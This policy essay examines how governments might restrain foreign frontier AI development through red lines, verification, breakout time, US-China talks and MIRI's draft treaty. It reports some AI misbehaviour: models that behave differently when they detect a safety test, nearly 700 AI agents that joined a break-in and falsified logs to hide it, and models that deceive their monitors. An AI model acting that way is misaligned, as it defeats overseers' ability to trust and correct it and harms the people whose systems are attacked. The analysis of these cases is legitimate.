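The mildest demand is that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, as the 22 leaders at the United Nations proposed for everyone. Testing delays sales by a few weeks or months. It can prevent the public from getting a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it does little about loss of control, because developers often use their best models internally long before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on data that Anthropic published in December, counts three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. Testing also doesn't slow development much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American laboratories that hold models back for testing keep improving them at the same speed, whereas limits on compute or on automated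 research would slow the laboratories down.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in ordinary use. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and 5 to 24 percent of the ordinary ones. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test, apparently because many misidentified its purpose. A more capable model might identify the purpose correctly and behave better than it would in real use.

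A stricter demand is a cap, which forbids models above a stated level of capability or training compute. The target state keeps the AI it already has and gives up future gains. A cap prevents loss of control only if it is below the level at which a system becomes uncontrollable, and nobody knows what that level is.

A temporary halt to frontier work stops new models altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt. They rate the risk of loss of control as low under a coordinated halt, medium if states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and high if governments leave companies mostly alone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their ratings are the judgments of convinced supporters. They also say that resuming safely could take decades of research, so the target state may doubt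 that the halt is temporary.

The harshest aim is to cripple the target state's whole AI industry, for example by making it close its large data centres. This would remove most of the danger from that country, but it would also deprive its hospitals, factories and armed forces of AI. Its leaders would probably see this as an attempt to keep them weak, and the restraining state could offer little to make up for the loss.

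| Demand | Danger it addresses | What the target state loses | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Mostly misuse by customers | Weeks or months of sales | They can test released models, but not models in internal use |
| Cap on capability or compute | Loss of control, if the cap is low enough | Future gains | Chips and electricity give a rough idea of compute; measuring capability takes access to the model |
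| Temporary halt | Loss of control over new models, while it lasts | Years of progress, perhaps decades | With difficulty, because a data centre looks much the same whatever it computes |
| Crippling the industry | Nearly all danger from that country, unless secret sites remain | Most civilian and military uses of AI | Closed sites are easy to see, hidden ones are not |

Testing alone is too little for a government that fears extinction. Crippling the industry goes further than necessary, since existing AI systems have not caused extinction. The remaining options are a cap or a halt, with testing as a first step that the target state might accept early.

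Companies have already shown how hard it is to check a halt. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A foreign government will find it even harder to check what a company is doing than competitors in the same city do.

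A halt also needs a definition of the work that must stop. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for one. Cutting the restricted work must substantially slow AI progress, companies must not be able to escape the limit by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the limit covers. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would also stop safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow some exemptions, though they would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than let dangerous work through. That preference suits a voluntary limit, but between rival states such a mistake could bring sanctions on a country that was complying.

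### What makes a red line usable

A red line is an activity that a government says it will respond to if another country undertakes it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set one at the United Nations in September 2012, when he said that Iran must not collect enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon. International inspectors regularly measured the stock, and Iran kept it below that amount, partly by turning some of it into material for reactor fuel. Nobody can prove that the speech was the reason, but the line had the properties that a red line for AI would need. Outsiders could observe the activity, Iran knew where the line was, and collecting the uranium was a necessary step towards the bomb.

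A demand that a country not build superintelligence is closely tied to the danger, but violations are hard to detect in time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that even the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or visible event. It recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and hold an exercise on when and how to intervene against China. Compliance with a limit on the size of data centres would be easy to observe, but most large data centres have nothing to do with superintelligence.

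The target state needs to know where the line is, how the restraining state will respond if it is crossed, and how to end that response. If the restraining state keeps the line vague so that nobody can work right up to it, the target state may cross it by accident. A precise line avoids this but encourages the target state to do everything just short of it, so the restraining state should leave a margin between the line and the danger.

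### Compute, capabilities and automated research

Training compute is the usual candidate for a red line. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why it worked well for several years. Developers improved their models mainly by using more chips and electricity, which regulators could track, and the resulting gains were roughly predictable.

The link between compute and danger has since weakened. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have stopped few of that year's Claude models, which include some that advanced the frontier.

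A rough calculation shows how small such a project can look. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. With newer chips, the same work would take fewer chips and less power. A fixed cap on compute also allows more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years.

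Dangerous capabilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading human monitoring, are closer to what the restraining state fears. But someone has to test the model itself to detect them, and by then the developer may already have built the forbidden system. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

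Measuring the share of AI research that AI itself carries out could give an earlier warning, because automated research may quickly take a laboratory from permitted models to forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August, Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken part in over 90 percent. OpenAI instead compares machine work with human work. Its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. There is no obvious way to convert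 between the two companies' figures.

Even invited outsiders struggle to measure this. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A red line based on automated research would therefore need the target state's cooperation.

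### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by a single measure, how well their models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included this measure in a broader plan to limit how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, beginning with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

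A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Researchers also call this number pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Assuming natural logarithms, that model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, as a geometric average. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent. He expects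 further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

For a restraining state, the advantage of limiting log-perplexity rather than compute is that the limit doesn't loosen as pretraining methods improve. Log-perplexity falls whether a developer adds chips or finds a better way to pretrain.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to a limit based on loss alone. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests:

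| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, with almost no drawback. He also expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In addition to the loss, he would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research.

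Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses. According to Mint's *Explained*, he warns that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, that they do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model can be compared with OpenAI's, however, because Microsoft used the same test text and divided it into tokens in the same way. But Pachocki did not name a first limit, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures and that the company left enforcement and the role of governments open.

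A restraining state can measure a foreign model's perplexity if the developer publishes the raw version, from before reinforcement learning. It can test that version on secret text that the developer could not have trained on. For unpublished models, it has to rely on the developer's report. Perplexity could therefore be a useful measure in an agreement that includes inspections, alongside a score for the finished model, but it is a poor red line for a state that can only watch from outside.

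### What outsiders can and cannot see

The physical side of AI is fairly visible. Chip purchases appear in company accounts and trade records, and satellites can photograph construction sites, cooling equipment and new power lines. Job advertisements show what skills a company wants, and anyone can test a model once its developer publishes it.

These signs show what a country could do more clearly than what it is doing. The same chips can be used to serve customers one week and train a new model the next. An outsider cannot see an improved algorithm or tell how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Published models can also understate progress. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. ChinaTalk believes that Chinese laboratories tend to release their best models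 quickly, so for now published models are a better guide to China than to the United States. Pressure from abroad could lead Chinese laboratories to delay or withhold releases.

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, and several of those on monitoring require weighing better detection against more intrusive inspection. One is which compute governments should monitor after a halt. If they watch only sites with more than 10,000 chips, a developer could spread the 32,000 chips of the earlier example over 32 sites of 1,000 each. The slower links between sites would delay the work but not necessarily prevent it. Watching every chip would mean inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. Another question is how governments can make sure that computers they already know about aren't violating a halt. The target state would have to grant them access to the site or to records of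 what the chips ran.

They think rival AI projects are probably easy to observe today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. McCandlish's figures suggest it may already be changing. Spies could find some of what other monitoring misses, though the target state would be angry if it discovered them.

Observers also misinterpret what they can see. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often misjudge Chinese AI by treating ambitions as achievements, resources as usable capabilities and single examples as representative. A new power station near a data centre is much stronger evidence of cheap electricity than of a bid for superintelligence.

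### How much time a warning leaves

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability once it decides to. The term comes from nuclear policy. American officials said the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, which would give other governments time to respond.

Suppose a target state could build a forbidden AI system in six months. If the restraining state needs two months to notice and one to decide what to do, three months remain:

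time left = breakout time − detection time − decision time = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 months.

Any response has to take effect within those three months. Cutting off the computing that the target state rents abroad might work in time, but a ban on new chip sales would not, because the state would use chips it already has. Slow measures must therefore be in place before anyone crosses the line. The restraining state can also shorten delays by passing laws and agreeing on a response with its allies in advance.

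The two months are optimistic because detection is a matter of chance. If observers have a 50 percent chance of noticing in any given month, they have a 75 percent chance of noticing within two months. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the two-month chance is only 36 percent. METR found that Anthropic's research pace had roughly doubled. If the target state's pace also doubled, its breakout time would fall to three months, and noticing and deciding would take all of that time.

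Breakout time also depends on what the target state may keep, so milder demands require better monitoring. Barnett and Scher ask how long different countries would need to make their own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. A country that must start with the chips could need many years. A country whose data centres stay open for customers during a halt could switch them back to training within days. A cap leaves even less time, because developers can keep practising just below it.

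Mandatory waiting periods don't lengthen breakout time. Dario Amodei wants American law to make laboratories wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to build the next. This could help governments monitor companies that obey, but a state breaking out would ignore it. Only physical limits, such as fewer chips, work against a state that cheats. The restraining state could instead move the line to a year away from the danger. The same delays would then leave nine months, but the line would forbid more harmless work and cause more false alarms.

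### Telling success from failure

The restraining state should decide in advance what would count as failure, since almost any later event can look like progress to officials who want the policy to continue. Many of the obvious signs have two explanations:

| What outsiders observe | If the policy is working | If it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new models, or weaker ones | Frontier work has slowed | Laboratories keep their best models secret |
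| Chip purchases and electricity use level off | Developers have stopped expanding | They have moved work abroad or found more efficient methods |
| Leading researchers stop publishing | They have moved to other work | They have joined a secret project |
| State spending on AI rises | The money goes to safety or everyday uses | The government has begun a crash programme |

One sign alone proves little. If published models get weaker while the state spends more and well-known researchers stop attending conferences, secrecy is a more likely explanation than a real slowdown. A slowdown is more likely if laboratories admit foreign scientists and report accidents.

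A larger lead over the target state is a poor test, because a lead alone does not protect anyone from loss of control over AI. It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer.

A forecast written down beforehand gives a better comparison. If analysts expect the target state to reach a capability in 12 months without pressure and it takes 18, the policy has gained at most six months. Some of the delay may have other causes. For example, if the restraining state has also slowed its own leading laboratories, foreign laboratories have fewer new models and methods to learn from. If the target state reaches the capability in nine months, the pressure may have made it hurry, and the restraining state should reconsider the policy before increasing the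 pressure.

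## Persuasion, bargaining and treaties

Once a restraining state can verify compliance with its demand, the approach that takes the least money and goodwill is to explain its concerns to the target state. If that fails, it can offer to accept the same limits, promise not to exploit its lead, or pay the target state to comply. Pressing allies and building a treaty that leaves outsiders worse off if they refuse to join take more money and goodwill.

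### Sharing evidence of danger

Shared science has changed a rival's mind before. In the 1980s, American and Soviet researchers calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Mikhail Gorbachev later said these findings had pushed him to act on arms control. It helped that Soviet scientists had run the calculations themselves. The AI equivalent would be to give Chinese laboratories a safety test to run on their own models, since they have little reason to trust an American report about an American model.

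Some of the evidence is already public, so officials in Beijing can read about it without Washington's help. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

Persuasion fails when the listener distrusts the speaker's motives. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten controls on China whatever was discussed.

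Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. Proof that a model can run most of a laboratory's research would frighten some officials but lead others to seek a similar model. A government trying to restrain foreign development can reduce this problem by sharing examples of developers losing control of their models, such as models deceiving their monitors, while withholding the methods that made those models capable.

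### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, which Asia Society blames mainly on how the talks were staffed.

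Xi received President Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. China announced a new AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that both presidents had agreed to it.

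The first round took place in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American side. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held the dialogue within their regular trade consultations. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this arrangement has an advantage because the trade negotiators meet often and their channel is fairly stable, but the talks are likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. A government worried about extinction should be uneasy about that, since trade negotiators may treat safety as something to exchange for tariff cuts.

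Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published texts afterwards. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions. They contain the same two commitments:

- a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by November (the American text) or in November (the Chinese one);
- a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

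The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general.

The presidents emphasized different things in their spoken remarks. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always be "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and that it led China by at least a year and meant to keep that lead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

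The incident channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Such a channel helps a restraining state prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not slow anyone's AI development.

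On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later his government restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected.

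Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated his call for human control. Trump and Bessent made stronger claims the next day. Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). In the Global Times report, Xi's remarks on AI concern human control in general, not military operations.

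After three summits, the two governments have committed in writing to talk and to warn each other about incidents. Neither has promised to limit training, research or the use of any model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump's language did change. He rejected brakes on AI in September, but in November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which may have influenced him more than anything the Chinese told him.

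### Offering mutual limits

The restraining state could go further and accept the same limits it asks of the other side. This would answer the suspicion that it only wants to win, but it would have to give up some of its own AI progress. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss such limits and shared definitions of the most urgent dangers.

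The same limit can affect two countries differently when one is ahead. Suppose the United States leads China by a year. If both accept a cap at today's best American level, China can keep working for a year and catch up. If both freeze development where it stands, the United States keeps its lead, and Chinese leaders may think the deal makes their inferiority permanent. Either version could stop superintelligence, so a government that fears extinction above all can accept the cap, but one that also fears domination will probably insist on the freeze.

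Unequal limits can hold for a while. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted, came to resent its lower limit, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI agreement might have to last for decades, so a ratio that one side considers humiliating would be a poor basis for it.

Mutual limits can also fail if one side cheats in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret programme. The United States had given up its own weapons three years earlier. If both sides start with small steps that outsiders can check, such as announcing large training runs in advance and letting foreign experts confirm a pause at one site, neither will lose much if the other cheats early on.

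### Promising not to use a lead

Even a rival that accepts the danger of losing control of AI may race because it fears what the leader would do with a decisive strategic advantage. The leader could try to reassure it by promising never to use AI against the rival's nuclear forces, letting foreign observers into its own laboratories, or giving other states a say over how it uses its most advanced systems.

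A promise is hard to trust when it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A state with a decisive advantage could break its word, and nobody could punish it. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States pledged in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia broke that pledge in 2014.

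Reassurance is therefore more effective when it removes an ability than when it states an intention. The agreement Bessent described on human involvement in military operations is the weaker kind, because outsiders cannot see whether a person or software approved an operation, and either government could quickly drop the rule. Observers in a laboratory would provide more reassurance, because the leader would have to expel them before breaking its promise, and the expulsion would serve as a warning.

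A government that fears extinction can avoid this problem more easily than one that wants to win. It can decline to build the system that would give it the advantage, so it needs to promise much less.

### Paying for restraint

A target state that stops AI development gives up income, military strength and perhaps a chance of winning the race. In return, the restraining state can offer access to existing AI models, computing power for medicine and industry, a share of the profits from AI, or concessions unrelated to AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a convincing promise to share the winner's benefits made the trailing state considerably more willing to pause.

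The price of getting a state to stop frontier AI development depends on what its leaders already believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they value continued development at $100 billion a year and would pay $30 billion a year themselves to avoid the danger. An offer then has to be worth at least $70 billion a year. If better evidence raises the amount they would pay to $60 billion, the price falls to $40 billion. If they think losing the race would be as bad as dying, no affordable payment will persuade them to stop.

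The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea shows how such a bargain can work and then break down. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were running. The freeze lasted eight years. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

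Offering chips in exchange for restraint would shorten the target state's breakout time. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres abroad is safer because the supplier can cut it off within a day, but the target state will value it less for the same reason. China also doesn't seem eager for second-best hardware, so offering it more of Nvidia's H200 chips would secure little restraint. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few orders had come in because the Chinese were building their own supply.

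If governments learn that they can be paid to stop an ambitious AI programme, some will start one for the money. Paying in instalments, each conditional on inspections, limits the payer's loss but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Pressing allies

A government has more influence over states that depend on it. The United States used that influence in the 1970s and 1980s to stop two friendly governments from building nuclear weapons.

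South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 soldiers in 1971. He arranged to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In late 1974 American officials worked out what he was doing, and they spent 1975 trying to stop the purchase. They threatened American loans for a South Korean power reactor, warned that the alliance was in danger, and pressed the suppliers, France and Canada. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. That May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that Washington would review its whole relationship with Seoul if the weapons work went on. Some research continued, and Park's interest revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw more troops. Park's successor closed down most of what was left in the early 1980s.

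Taiwan took longer to give up its nuclear weapons program, which it had begun in the 1960s after China's first nuclear test. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, and the following year the United States made it dismantle equipment that could do so. The United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, which Taiwan relied on for power station fuel, and warned that security ties would suffer. But by the late 1980s Taiwan was building a new extraction facility. The Americans knew because Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was working for the CIA. He fled to the United States in January 1988, and within weeks the United States got Taiwan to agree to shut down its main research reactor.

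In both cases the ally needed American protection more than it needed the bomb. The United States also had good information, and it kept most of the pressure private, so the governments could give way without public humiliation. But both governments wanted the bomb because they doubted American protection, so a threat to withdraw that protection could work only if they believed they would keep it by obeying. Pressure on friends can also fail, as it did with Israel, which resisted American questions about its reactor at Dimona in the 1960s and became a nuclear power.

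The United States could use similar methods to restrain allies that host AI laboratories or make chips and chipmaking tools. These methods would not work on China, which relies on its own army and nuclear weapons and regards the United States as the main threat to its security, so the United States has no protection to withdraw. The nearest substitute is threatening to withdraw access to technology, but China has been working for years to need less of it. A process that takes twelve years would also be far too slow if superintelligence could arrive in two.

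The precedent is even worse for a smaller state trying to restrain others. A British government that wanted to slow American AI would be in South Korea's position, asking the country that protects it to change its policy.

### A treaty that is costly to refuse

Treaties can give countries economic reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned its members from trading in those chemicals with non-members. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries to switch to other products. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The British bill to ban superintelligence uses the same idea, calling for measures to encourage other countries to join.

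The ozone treaty had the advantage that industry could make substitutes for the restricted chemicals at a tolerable cost. A government that wants a superintelligence has no such substitute, although specialised AI might satisfy much of the demand for better medicines or cheaper software. A treaty of this kind also needs members that control most of what outsiders want. If either the United States or China stayed out, it could supply the other non-members.

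Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher also worked on the case for a global halt. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

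Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, but each of the two countries could also check the other by its own means. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows when development would reach that point, members must also stop activities that materially advance towards it.

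The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column assumes they run at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
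| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than 6 months |

The chip limit therefore makes the main ban hard to break on unmonitored machines, but it is much less effective at enforcing the lower limits. Given enough time, a group with 16 chips could carry out a run that requires approval without getting it. The draft's upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

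Members would find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections, and move them into monitored sites. They would also track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the sites, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the monitoring.

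**Research.** Members would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it unavoidable. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, 16 chips that need five years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in about ten weeks three years from now. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft treats this as practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

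**States that stay out.** Non-members could not obtain AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. They could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include military force. The draft provides for dispute resolution to avoid needless action, but according to a footnote, states should treat a single superintelligence built by an outsider as a danger comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

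The restrictions would end when researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments could prevent misuse. That might take decades. For governments unwilling to start with the whole scheme, Scher and colleagues suggest introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Costs and criticisms of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues argue in the draft that leaving superintelligence to a handful of company executives would concentrate power far more.

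That answer will not satisfy people who think superintelligence is distant or controllable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary safeguards can keep up, the agreement would impose surveillance and lose decades of progress to prevent something that was not going to happen. Because so many of its burdens would begin immediately, the case for it depends more on the size of the risk than the case for a milder treaty would.

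People who accept the risk can still doubt that the plan would work. Restricting research is probably its weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a small computer can come up with a good new training method, and a government hiding a project would not let its researchers speak freely in interviews. Another weakness is that the plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a state with working data centres could break out of the agreement quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and their factories might put superintelligence a decade or more away.

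The draft also presumes that any AI development exceeding its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. This closes a loophole, since no government would admit to that aim. But a university's unlicensed experiment could also become grounds for sanctions or harsher measures against its country.

The plan has become harder to carry out since it was published in November 2025. It aims to stop AI development before systems can automate AI research, because rules that cover only training would not contain a model that already could. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models lead about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably also have to control how companies run existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

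Political agreement is further off than any of this. The draft depends on two governments fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other, and in 2026 the two governments could not agree in writing on more than a dialogue and an incident channel. For now, the draft is mainly useful as a list of what a serious halt would involve, which a government can use to judge the weaker versions on offer.

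### Whether restraint at home helps

Negotiators disagree about whether to stop first and then ask, or to keep building until the other side stops too.

The best historical argument for stopping first comes from 1963. On 10 June President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The United States gave up little by pausing, because it had recently completed a large series of tests, but the announcement made its offer believable. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because the restraining state's own laboratories are part of the danger and stopping them has value even if the rival does not follow.

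The argument against a unilateral pause is that a rival won't make concessions for something it is already getting, and that pausing would give up a lead that took years and hundreds of billions of dollars to build. This argument also has a Cold War example. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in 1987, having gained nothing from the pause. Over the same years, NATO put new missiles into Western Europe while offering to remove them if the Soviet Union gave up its equivalents. In December 1987, both sides agreed to destroy the whole class.

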